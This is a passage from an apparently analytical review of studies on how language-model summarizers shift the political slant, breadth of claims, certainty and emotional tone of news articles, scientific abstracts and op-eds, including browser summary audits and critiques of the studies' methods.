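Liu and colleagues also tested whether the programs favoured one political direction by giving them only articles labelled centre. BRIO produced more right-leaning than left-leaning summaries, while most of the language models produced more left-leaning ones. Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, examined the leftward tendency without sorting texts into left, centre and right. They collected 20,344 articles from 2019 to 2024 on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models (LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and Google's PaLM 2) summarized each article three times, once with no political instruction, once from a pro-Democratic viewpoint and once from a pro-Republican one.

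To find out which of the two party versions the default resembled more, Vijay and colleagues trained one classifier to tell default summaries from Democratic ones and another to tell them from Republican ones. The harder it is to tell two sets of texts apart, the more alike they presumably are. Their polarization index is

P = accuracy (Democratic versus default) − accuracy (Republican versus default)

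If the first classifier is right 60% of the time and the second 64%, P is −4 points, and the default is closer to the Democratic version. In the published version of the paper, Vijay and colleagues report that P was negative on average for all five topics, from −2.1 points for LGBTQ+ rights to −3.6 for guns. The most negative single value was −9.5, also for guns.

These differences between the two classifiers are small, and both classification tasks were hard. On abortion, for example, accuracy in telling default from Democratic summaries ranged from 52% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. The classifiers could also use any difference in wording, political or not. One Democratic summary contains the phrase "As a democrat newspaper", which identifies it whatever its stance. If one party's summaries contain more such phrases than the other's, the index will shift even if the default summaries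 stay the same.

A bigger problem is that the index leaves out the source articles. Vijay and colleagues gathered the articles through Google News, and if these were on average closer to Democratic language, faithful summaries would be too. A negative index would then reflect the news supply, not the models. The paper's main example does suggest that the models play a role, though. One default summary of an article about hoax calls reporting shootings at New Mexico schools says the hoaxes show an "urgent need for gun control" and recommends such policies without attributing the recommendation to anyone. Its wording is almost identical to that of the Democratic summary. A news report about hoax calls is unlikely to have contained that appeal, so the model probably turned a report into an advocacy text. "Gun Control" is capitalized in the summary, which may mean that the prompt named the topic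 and so invited a comment on it.

The models also shared much of their party vocabulary. Between different models, the average overlap was about 41% for the most typical Democratic words and 37% for the Republican ones. Vijay and colleagues report higher averages, 55% and 52%, because they include each model's perfect overlap with itself. If models use similar phrasing, advocates who switch to another model might get much the same summary, but these results are only weak evidence of that because the models are old and small.

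### Centre-collapse in nine models

Kennedy and colleagues tested a newer set of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. Each model wrote one-line summaries of about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words) for 1,000 articles, with equal numbers labelled left, centre and right. Four prompts asked for a faithful, centrist, left-leaning or right-leaning summary. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled every summary. The table gives the share of summaries whose label matched the target. For faithful summaries, the target was the article's own label.

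| Model | Faithful | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43% | 85% | 97% | 61% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 52% | 95% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44% | 64% | 95% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 89% | 94% | 61% |
| Grok 4 | 44% | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 41% | 12% | 89% | 7% |

Most summaries that missed their target were labelled centre, and those meant to lean one way were rarely labelled as leaning the other. Kennedy and colleagues call this centre-collapse, a tendency of models to label or write texts as politically centrist whatever the source. Grok 4 was the exception and could write recognizably partisan summaries in both directions. The four smaller models with downloadable weights, including Qwen, had the most trouble with right-leaning summaries, only 7% to 17% of which got the intended label.

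At first sight the "faithful" column is the most worrying for an advocate. Even the best model matched the article's label less than half the time, and pure guessing would match it a third of the time. But the column also depends on how well the judge can label the articles themselves. In another part of the study, Gemini 3 Pro labelled 12,000 full articles from the same collection, again with equal numbers of each label. Its agreement with the reference labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.205, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With three equally common labels, that converts to

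accuracy = 1/3 + (2/3 × 0.205) = 0.47

A program that returned every article unchanged would score about 47% for faithfulness. The nine models scored 38% to 44%, only 3 to 9 points lower. Sampling error on 1,000 summaries is about 3 points either way. The rest of the gap may come partly from lost stance and partly from the effect of length on the judge. Low faithfulness scores alone therefore can't show that the summaries lost the articles' stance.

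Grok and Gemini preserved articles' politics about equally well, with 44.2% of Grok's summaries rated faithful and 43.5% of Gemini's. Grok stood out only when the prompt asked for a slant, which is a different skill from summarizing someone else's view.

The left and right columns are better evidence. Gemini 3 Pro recognized 95% of Grok's left-leaning summaries and 83% of its right-leaning ones, so it can detect a strong slant in 100 tokens. When it labelled other models' partisan summaries as centre, those summaries were probably milder than Grok's. All nine models also scored higher on left than on right. The cause may be the models themselves or a judge that misses milder conservative cues, and a second judge would help show which.

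Kennedy and colleagues attribute centre-collapse to safety training, which may push models towards cautious language, but they didn't vary that training, so this remains a guess. A cleaner test of summaries could use Grok's steered texts from their study, which resemble short advocacy texts and most of which the judge labels correctly. If other models summarized these texts and the labels shifted to centre, the judge's trouble with ordinary news would no longer be a good explanation, although shorter wording and careful attribution could still mislead the judge.

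A second study from 2026 also found movement towards the centre. In *What Stays and What Goes*, an extended abstract for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Savgira, Kreiss and Hosseinmardi used their own prompts to test chatbots. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* cites their findings that summarization reduced ideological bias and that the summaries differed between news from liberal and conservative outlets. Both findings can be true because a model can move both sides' news towards the centre but move one side's further.

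### Changing only a name

A researcher who changes only one detail of an article doesn't have to determine the article's true leaning. When Zhou and Tan swapped Trump and Biden, the summaries mentioned Trump less and presented him more as an individual and less as part of a collective such as an administration. The differences were largest when the politician featured heavily in the source. Op-eds for or against a politician feature that politician heavily, so they may be more susceptible to the effect than general news.

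The outlet name attached to an article can also change how a model summarizes it. In *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, Park and Kim (2025) had models summarize 450 articles, changing only the outlet named in the prompt. The nine outlets included HuffPost, BBC News and Breitbart. Naming an outlet changed how the summaries treated the people and organizations mentioned in the articles, compared with summaries written without an outlet name. For Mistral Small, the most affected model, the share treated positively changed by an average of 8 percentage points, the share treated negatively by 16 and the share treated neutrally by 18.

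These figures show the size of the changes but not their direction, and they overstate the effect of the outlet. Park and Kim generated the summaries at a temperature of 0.3, which leaves some randomness in the choice of words. Even two summaries with the same outlet name would differ somewhat, and the figures include that variation. A short summary may also contain only five or six names, so relabeling one can move a share by nearly 20 points. Comparing several runs with the same outlet name would show how much variation to subtract.

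A separate classifier gave some support for a directional effect. Summaries by Google's Gemma 2 leaned toward the politics of the outlet that the prompt named as the article's source, but not every model's summaries did. Park and Kim also asked five people to judge summaries of ten articles under different outlet names. Four of them saw the political leaning change more often than stay the same. This small check has the same gap as the main test, since readers might also see a change between two summaries that differ only by chance.

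The outlet's name had a clearer effect when the models labelled articles instead of summarizing them. The labels tended to shift towards the outlet's reputation. Even invented right-wing names moved Qwen 2.5's average label 0.36 to 0.45 points to the right on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Llama 3.3 once ignored its instruction to summarize and added a note that the article's stance did not fit the outlet named in the prompt. Anyone testing summaries of op-eds should therefore remove the outlet's name before giving a text to the summarizer or the judge, or run each text under several names.

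### Neutral summaries compared with partisan coverage

In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) tested whether different models' "neutral" summaries have the same political slant. They asked Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT for neutral summaries of 1,018 reports on political events from centrist outlets. They then used embeddings to measure each summary's similarity to a left-leaning and a right-leaning outlet's coverage of the same event. They counted a summary as tilted right if it was closer to the right-leaning article.

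Most summaries were about equally similar to left- and right-leaning coverage. Gemini's were slightly closer to right-leaning coverage than the other models' summaries. These differences were statistically significant but tiny, at 0.003 to 0.005 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. The largest, between Gemini and GPT, had an effect size of 0.14, meaning the average difference was about a seventh of its typical variation from event to event. If that variation follows a bell curve, Gemini's summary was the more right-leaning of the two for about 55 or 56 events in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference. GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen did not differ significantly from one another.

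The comparison ranks the models against one another but does not measure how far any model's summary moved from its source. To measure that, Zhang and colleagues would have to subtract the centrist report's similarity to each side, since a summary of a report that already resembled the left-leaning article would resemble it too. Embeddings also don't isolate stance, so a difference of 0.005 may have nothing to do with politics. Still, a strong and consistent preference for one party's account would probably have produced a larger difference. Vijay and colleagues' leftward differences were small too, so neither study supports the claim that models routinely turn ordinary news into partisan writing.

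### Why the drift seemed to change direction

In the older tests stance moved in both directions, while in the newer ones it mostly moved towards the centre. Differences in the judges' errors probably explain much of this. For example, two judges might each mislabel 40 of the same 100 faithful summaries of left-leaning op-eds. If the first judge's errors split evenly between "right" and "centre", 20 summaries will appear to have crossed to the right and 20 to have moved to the centre. If the second judge mislabels all 40 as "centre", all 40 will appear flattened.

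Liu and colleagues' classifier seems to have behaved like the first judge, at least on short texts, and large language models often behave like the second. Zhang and colleagues also had their four models label news articles, and Gemini was the most likely to mislabel left-leaning and right-leaning articles as centrist. Kennedy and colleagues used a Gemini model as their only judge of summaries. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter even for full articles. BERT, an older kind of language model, classed 41% of the BBC's coverage of Israel and Hamas before the war as centrist, while Gemini classed 89% of it as neutral. BERT labelled 33% of the Guardian's wartime coverage as left, while DeepSeek labelled 69% of it as left.

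The results also depend on where the articles start. Liu and colleagues measured which way each program tended to shift centrist articles, which can only stay in the centre or move outwards. Two-thirds of Kennedy and colleagues' articles started at the left or right end of a three-label scale, where any shift is towards the centre or across to the other side. A model that pulled every text towards a point slightly left of centre could produce leftward drift in the first study and flattening in the second, so the two results are compatible even without any change in the models.

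The studies gave models different instructions. Vijay and colleagues' default prompt had no political instruction, Kennedy and colleagues asked for faithfulness, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly asked for neutrality. A model that flattens an op-ed when asked for a neutral summary is following the prompt. Examples in a prompt can also affect a summary's stance. Liu and colleagues showed ChatGPT an article with its human summary before asking for its own. ChatGPT's summary was more likely to move right if the human summary had moved right, and more likely to move left if the human summary had moved left. Kennedy and colleagues' prompts all included one left, one centrist and one right example, even when they asked for a faithful summary.

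Changes in the models are probably part of the explanation too. Older summarizers learned mainly by imitating reference summaries, many of which present only part of the story. T5's summary of the centrist Biden article kept the obstacles in his way and dropped the analysis of how different groups had voted. Leaving material out like this can tilt a text in either direction. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) also found shifts both ways in older models' summaries of news interviews. Between 7.3% and 8.6% went from neutral to negative framing, and at least 8.9% from negative to neutral. Chatbots have since had much more training in how to answer people, which may favour an even tone. In the browser audit, which used a modern judge on recent products, slanted articles lost their slant far more often than neutral articles gained one, so centre-collapse is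 unlikely to be only a product of Kennedy and colleagues' choice of judge.

An experiment could separate these explanations. The programs from 2023 and current models would summarize the same left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning op-eds, using the same plain prompt. Liu and colleagues' classifier and a current model would each label the political leaning of every op-ed and summary, and people would check a sample. If the classifier labeled the old programs' summaries of left-leaning op-eds as right-leaning but the current model did not, the early reversals were mostly measurement errors. If both sets of labels showed reversals in the old summaries and flattening in the new ones, the summarizing models have changed.

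## Laboratory tests on strength of claim and tone

A political label does not show how sure an author is, how broad her claims are or how angry she sounds. Researchers have measured these properties mostly outside politics, testing strength of claim on scientific and medical texts, and tone on product reviews, broadcast interviews and news. None of the tests below used op-eds, campaign briefs or speeches, so applying the results to advocacy texts takes some guesswork.

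### Three ways to broaden a claim

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They used 200 abstracts from leading medical and general science journals and 100 full articles on clinical studies, and deliberately left out opinion pieces and commentaries.

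The researchers looked for three changes. A claim about a particular group can become a generic, a statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were already on certain treatments or none. The summary by Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for youths with the disease. A past-tense result can also become a present-tense one. In one trial, coffee "did not result in" more irregular heartbeats, while the summary said that it "does not significantly increase" them. Finally, a finding can become a recommendation. One abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet", and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered".

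Two coders judged whether each text contained a broad conclusion of any of these kinds. The table gives the counts for the 100 medical abstracts, which all ten models summarized. The accuracy prompt included an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
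| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| LLaMA 2 | 51 | not tested |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 93 |

Claude models broadened claims least, and Peters and Chin-Yee report that none of the three produced summaries that differed significantly from the originals. I don't find that very reassuring, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet introduced a broad conclusion in 22 summaries and removed one in 2. If it were equally likely to do either, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 tries. The counts also rise from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7, which fits the paper's finding that newer models tended to do worse, with ChatGPT-4.5 as an exception.

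Recommendations matter most for advocacy, since an op-ed is usually written to make one. Peters and Chin-Yee sort the changes by type in the 1,600 summaries that the four older models wrote at the standard setting. In 40 of these, a finding became a recommendation, and in 58, a recommendation became a finding. Both changes were rare, but the models were at least as likely to drop advice as to add it. Almost all of the broadening came from generic claims and the present tense.

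### Expert summaries, prompts and temperature

Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with existing summaries by experts writing for NEJM Journal Watch, a service that summarizes medical research for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the original articles, but those by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were. The odds that the models' summaries contained a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for the experts' summaries.

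The paper describes the odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", but a ratio of odds is not a ratio of probabilities. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If, hypothetically, 40% of the expert summaries contained a broad conclusion, their odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 3.23, or a probability of 76%. The models' summaries would then contain broad conclusions about twice as often as the experts' summaries. That gap is still large, and it was much wider for ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than for GPT-4 Turbo.

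Overall, prompting models to be accurate raised the odds of a broad conclusion by about 90% compared with a plain request. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with how telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, though they didn't test this. Telling models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

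Lowering the temperature, which makes the wording less random, worked better. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, where a model nearly always picks its most probable next word, than at 0.7. But most chatbot apps don't let users change the temperature.

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, objects that Peters and Chin-Yee's study shows models relaxing the careful wording of abstracts, not exaggerating the evidence. The objection has some force, because most readers of a coffee trial want to know how coffee affects people now, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were justified. They checked the summaries against the source. I think that is the right standard for advocacy, because if a campaigner limits her claim to three districts, the limit is part of what she is willing to defend.

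However, their coding scheme would need changes before anyone used it on op-eds. A typical op-ed is in the present tense, refers to whole categories ("landlords", "the young") and recommends something, so the scheme would count it as broad on all three grounds before any model summarized it. If a summary then removed the limits from the op-ed's one careful claim, the scheme would register no change. A test for advocacy would have to compare the source and summary claim by claim.

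### Hedges in newer models

The broad conclusions that Peters and Chin-Yee found often kept a hedge such as "may" or "suggests", so their results concern the breadth of claims more than their certainty. No known study has rerun their test on models from 2026. The closest follow-up is the study by Belem and colleagues, which measured only certainty.

Models paraphrased single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, simplified them or rewrote them as news. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each source with its rewrite, both unlabeled, and chose the more certain one. It did this twice for each pair, reversing the order the second time. Certainty is hard to judge, and the people who checked 240 pairs agreed only weakly (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.25), but GPT-5.4-mini matched their average view better than a typical individual did.

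When the task was to rewrite a scientific finding as a newspaper would report it, the five main models changed its certainty in 44% to 75% of cases. By the same measure, human-written news reports of these findings changed it in 24%, although journalists had more context and different aims. Larger models also changed certainty often, but not all in the same direction:

| Larger model | Certainty raised | Certainty lowered |
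|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15% | 31% |

GPT-5.4 weakened findings twice as often as it strengthened them. The same advocate could therefore sound overconfident in one chatbot's summary and timid in another's, and the generalization that models drop hedges would be wrong for one of the most widely used model families.

Besides sentence rewriting, Belem and colleagues tested whole-document tasks, including summarizing, on 500 academic abstracts. The five smaller models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims that could be matched to the source. They raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it, and the ratio was highest for Claude Haiku 4.5. People had not validated the judge on these longer texts, so the ratios are provisional.

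Two of these results seem to contradict Peters and Chin-Yee. Claude was no longer the reliable exception, and a temperature of 0 made certainty distortion worse, mostly by raising certainty further. The two teams measured different properties in different models, so both could be right. My guess, which neither team tested, is that the effect of a temperature of 0 depends on the model's most likely wording, because it removes random variation from that wording. Summaries would become more faithful if the most likely wording stays close to the source, but less faithful if it changes "suggests" to "shows", since the model would no longer occasionally keep "suggests".

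The findings on prompts are easier to reconcile. Naming the property to preserve seems to help, whereas a general request for accuracy helps little or, with the models of 2025, does harm. Belem and colleagues added three instructions one after another: to keep the meaning, to avoid unsupported content and to preserve certainty. The share of paraphrases that raised certainty fell from 26.7% to 24.6% after the first two instructions and to 19.4% after the third. Only the third brought increases and decreases roughly into balance, and even then about 40% of the rewrites changed the certainty.

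The kind of hedge also matters. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), which looked at summaries of Japanese medical videos on YouTube, reports that compressing the transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones rose slightly, though not enough to offset the loss. A summary may therefore lose more of an advocate's caution if she says "I could be wrong, but" in a speech than if she writes "the evidence suggests".

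Scientific abstracts offer indirect evidence of the same tendency. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words in abstracts on machine learning and language processing fell by 23% after language models came into wide use, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words. Models may have removed hedges while helping to write the abstracts, but a change in the field's topics or writing conventions could also explain the drop.

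Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate 18 research conclusions in generic, past-tense and hedged versions. Both models rated the generic statements as more widely applicable and more credible than laypeople did, and laypeople rated them higher than psychologists and biomedical researchers did. The survey also asked which wording would best report a finding. Of the people surveyed, 64% chose "this study suggests" and 6% chose the bare generic, such as "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the bare generic 52% of the time, explaining in one answer that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek mostly chose "this study suggests", as people did. A model's ratings and explanations are weak evidence of how it summarizes, but ChatGPT-5's choices are consistent with a tendency to broaden claims.

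### Tone in reviews and interviews

The most detailed figures on tone come from *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study of news interviews mentioned in the previous section. Four small or older models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Alessa and colleagues call this label "framing", but it measures evaluative tone. The table gives each change in tone as a percentage of all summaries.

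| Texts and model | Positive to neutral | Negative to neutral | Neutral to positive | Neutral to negative | Positive to negative | Negative to positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, GPT-3.5 | 7.4 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Reviews, Llama 3 8B | 6.7 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Reviews, Llama 3.2 3B | 6.2 | 3.7 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Reviews, Phi-3-mini | 21.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
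| Interviews, GPT-3.5 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.9 | 8.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interviews, Llama 3 8B | 2.3 | 8.9 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Interviews, Llama 3.2 3B | 2.3 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Interviews, Phi-3-mini | 2.4 | 13.1 | 2.6 | 7.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Reviews are the closest thing here to advocacy, because reviewers give a verdict and often want others to act on it. Summaries shifted the tone of reviews toward neutral more often than away from it. With GPT-3.5, 11.3% of the summaries moved to neutral and 3.1% moved away from it. The other models show the same pattern, which is by far the strongest in Phi-3-mini. Outright reversals were rare, at 1.6% to 4.0% of reviews and under 1% of interviews. The most common change was from positive to neutral, but that doesn't prove that summaries weaken praise more readily than criticism, because the percentages are shares of all summaries. If most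 of the reviews were positive to begin with, there were more positive reviews that could become neutral.

In the interviews, by contrast, 11.2% of Llama 3 8B's summaries moved to neutral and 10.6% moved away from it. Random errors by the judge would produce similar rates in both directions even if every summary were faithful. Alessa and colleagues checked the judge only on reviews, where its labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. I would therefore take the shift toward neutral in reviews more seriously than the changes in interviews, though a judge that finds less emotion in shorter texts could have exaggerated the shift in reviews.

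Some of the changes may not be mistakes. In the paper's main example, a customer praises a tablet's apps and wallpaper, then complains about its storage and battery and returns it. The judge labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, but the summary's "I will be returning it" fairly reports the customer's decision. Averaging the tone of a whole text can hide its verdict, which a good summary may make clear.

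Alessa and colleagues tested 18 remedies, 15 of them for summaries. Some were prompts, such as telling the model to be an "unbiased summarizer" and preserve the original sentiment. Others had the model summarize the beginning, middle and end of the text separately, or adjusted the probabilities of words as it wrote. Each of the 15 was tested on three models and two kinds of text, and the remedies reduced changes of tone in 27 of the 90 trials. Fifteen of those 27 were Phi-3-mini's summaries of reviews, where every remedy helped but the model had started out far worse than the others. With Llama 3.2 3B, every remedy made changes of tone in summaries of reviews more frequent, and the "unbiased summarizer" prompt raised the rate from 14.9% to 24.0%.

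The method that Alessa and colleagues single out as most effective for tone lowered the rate for Llama 3 8B's reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%, a difference that could be due to chance, and raised the rate for interviews in all three models. It also works by making negative words less probable, so it seems poorly suited to an op-ed that calls something a disgrace. The "unbiased summarizer" prompt has a similar problem, because some people would call any summary that kept an angry text's sentiment biased. A remedy for advocacy texts has to preserve the author's judgement, whether positive or negative, rather than aim for a calm tone.

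### Keeping the moral words

Liscio and colleagues started from the idea that journalists choose or quote morally charged words on purpose, so a summary should keep as many of them as it can. They had three models summarize 60 news articles in up to 200 words each, using five prompts. The plain prompt asked for a summary, and the direct prompt also asked the model to preserve the author's moral framing. The third had the model list the morally charged words first and then try to keep them. The last two gave the model a list of these words, one from a classifier trained on human labels and the other from the human labels themselves.

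The articles contained about 19 labelled moral words on average. The table shows how many of them remained in Llama 3 70B's summaries and how well readers thought the summaries preserved the moral framing, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Method | Moral words kept | Crowd score | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 5.9 | 3.15 | 2.83 |
| Direct prompt | 6.5 | 3.22 | 3.46 |
| Model's own list | 7.3 | 3.20 | 3.67 |
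| Classifier's list | 8.8 | 3.40 | 3.96 |
| Human list | 10.0 | 3.33 | 3.71 |

For the crowd scores, 62 American readers highlighted the morally framed passages in an article and rated how well each survived. They gave slightly but significantly higher ratings to summaries based on lists from the classifier or from people. Eight researchers on media and communication judged summaries of 24 of the articles and rated every other method above the plain prompt, including simply asking for the moral framing, which lay readers had not noticeably preferred. Summaries based on the classifier's list were about 14% longer than plain ones, which gave them more room for charged language, although length did not predict the readers' scores.

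Summaries made with the human list kept the most moral words, but both groups rated them lower than those made with the classifier's list, though the differences were not significant. Liscio and colleagues suspect that a model working through a long list gives less space to the article's main points. Neither the automatic measures of summary quality nor the number of moral words kept correlated significantly with the crowd's ratings, so counting moral words can't yet replace human readers.

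Quotations made up 9% of the articles' text but contained 16% of the moral words. The articles averaged 4.3 quotations. Plain summaries kept 1.2, while summaries written with any of the three word lists kept between 3.3 and 4.0. Experts praised summaries that retained phrases such as "stupid and cruel" and criticized those that dropped them. In a summary of an op-ed, a quotation also attributes the heated words to their author.

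Quotations in a summary can still be inaccurate, though. In one article, protesters called it "very regrettable" that the United States had taken "a negative stand" on climate policy. The summary based on the model's own list reduced this to two quoted words, saying they had called the American plan a "regrettable" and "negative" stand.

Telling a model to look for moral language can also lead it to add some that the article did not contain. When experts explained why they preferred one summary to another, 23% of their remarks on summaries based on the model's own list concerned such additions, as did 14% of those on the direct prompt. The figure was under 3% for both the plain prompt and the classifier's list. In one case, the summary called a revelation a blow to the Trump campaign when the article had not. Experts made only about 40 remarks per method, so the exact percentages mean little.

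### Broader claims in a cooler tone

Together, these studies suggest that a summary can strengthen an author's factual claims while weakening the emotion she expresses. A model that writes like an encyclopedia, in general, present-tense statements with little emotion, would cut both "may" and "shameful". The browser audit fits the emotional part of this pattern, since it found less anger and fear in summaries. But no study here measured breadth, certainty and tone on the same texts, and GPT-5.4's tendency to weaken findings shows that the pattern won't hold for every model.

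An invented sentence from an op-ed shows how the two changes can combine:

> At least three of the nine care homes that Harbour Group bought last year may have left residents without a nurse at night, and it is shameful that the minister still takes the company's calls.

A summary might run:

> The author argues that Harbour Group's care homes leave residents without a nurse at night, and questions the minister's contact with the company.

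The summary changes "at least three of the nine" to all the company's homes, including any it owned before last year. It changes "may have left" to "leave", which is more certain and describes the present. It also weakens "shameful" to "questions". The writer was careful about the facts and furious with the minister, but the summary makes her factual claims sweeping and her criticism polite. Harbour Group could refute the summary, but not the op-ed, by pointing to one home with a night nurse.

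A single score might miss all of this. Asked how strongly each text criticizes the company and the minister, a judge could give both the same rating, because the wider accusation makes up for the milder language. The stance is the same too. The damage appears only if someone scores breadth, certainty and tone separately, and avoiding it takes about ten more words:

> The author says that at least three of the nine care homes Harbour Group bought last year may have left residents without a nurse at night, and calls the minister's continued contact with the company "shameful".

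## Audits of summaries in web browsers and news assistants

Laboratory tests use a researcher's prompt, but a browser's summary feature uses the company's own prompt and choice of model, so only an audit of the finished product can show what happens to the text. The largest such audit, the study of three browsers mentioned above, found that summaries were mostly accurate. Public broadcasters had previously tested assistants that search for the news and answer questions about it, with much worse results.

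### How the browser audit worked

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers*, sampled 1,000 political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 from each of 15 American outlets. Five outlets lean left (including MSNBC and the New York Times), five are centrist, and five lean right (including Fox News and the Wall Street Journal). In February and March 2026, a program opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, and asked the built-in assistant for its default summary. After removing videos and very short pieces, the researchers had 13,777 articles that all three browsers had summarized, for a total of 41,331 summaries.

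GPT-5.2 rated the articles and summaries for ideological bias, stance toward each party, anger and fear. Smaller trained classifiers rated personal tone and how engaging the writing was. GPT-5.5 fact-checked each summary against its article, sentence by sentence. On average, the article fully supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. The share of supported sentences was 88.3% for Edge, 83.4% for Comet and 76.6% for Chrome. The outlet's political leaning made almost no difference.

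A researcher read 880 sentences from 90 summaries and found some inaccuracy in 163, but only nine of those contained a made-up claim. Two other kinds of error were more common and matter more to an advocate. The summaries credited a claim to the wrong person or group in 51 sentences and overstated or overinterpreted the article in 37, together one sentence in ten. In one article, a single rights advocate predicted that about 200 immigration agents would begin pre-dawn sweeps in Chicago. The summary attributed the prediction to "rights advocates and local officials", which made it appear to have official backing.

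### How many articles lost their slant

About seven in ten slanted articles received summaries that were no less slanted on the audit's five-point scale, though a scale that coarse can miss smaller changes. Averaged across the browsers, summaries were less slanted than the original for 28.3% of the 2,919 left-leaning articles and 33.3% of the 2,477 right-leaning ones.

Xia and colleagues report two figures for neutral articles that seem to conflict. They found that 94.7% of the 8,381 neutral articles received neutral summaries, which leaves 5.3% that didn't, yet they put the rate of introduced ideological bias at 2.6%. The 2.6% is most likely the average of two rates, one for neutral articles whose summaries leaned left and one for those whose summaries leaned right. Two rates that add up to 5.3% would average about 2.6%. They seem to have calculated other headline figures the same way. Their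 30.8% for slanted articles is midway between 28.3% and 33.3%, and their 33.0% for articles with a partisan stance is exactly the mean of four separate rates. Because a neutral article can gain a slant in either direction, the chance that it gains one at all is 5.3%.

If random mistakes by the judge produced the higher figure, mistakes at the same rate would make about 8% of slanted articles look flattened, rather than the 4% calculated earlier from the 2.6% figure. That is still far below the observed 31%, but the average hides large differences between browsers. The table shows how many texts received each label.

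| Texts | Left-leaning | Neutral | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 2,919 | 8,381 | 2,477 |
| Edge summaries | 2,182 | 10,303 | 1,292 |
| Chrome summaries | 2,294 | 9,350 | 2,133 |
| Comet summaries | 2,666 | 8,642 | 2,469 |

Random errors that affect articles and summaries equally should leave these totals roughly unchanged. The number of slanted texts fell by 36% in Edge and 18% in Chrome, but only 5% in Comet. By the judge's labels, Comet softened about a fifth of the slanted articles, but enough neutral articles gained a slant to cancel most of the change. These net figures may understate flattening, because neutral articles that really gain a slant offset slanted ones that really lose it. The evidence for flattening is strong for Edge, fairly good for Chrome and weak for Comet.

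### Anger, fear and the author's voice

The summaries reduced anger more often than political slant. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56.1% received calmer summaries, while 2.3% of the articles without anger received angry ones. Edge reduced anger in 73% of angry articles, Chrome in 53% and Comet in 42%. The judge found strong anger in 791 articles, but in 249 of Comet's summaries, 118 of Chrome's and 37 of Edge's.

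Fear declined less, with summaries reducing it in 21.2% of the articles that expressed it and introducing it in 11.7% of those that didn't. To find out why, Xia and colleagues read 70 articles without fear for which all three summaries had added some. Usually the summary had stated a criticism or threat more directly and dropped the hedges and context around it. For example, an MSNBC article spent 20 paragraphs on a promised "DOGE dividend", a payment to the public from government savings, and included quotations from both sides and detailed arithmetic. The summaries opened with the claim that the payments almost certainly wouldn't happen. Condensing a text can make its claims sound stronger and more alarming even when the browser usually tones down emotion.

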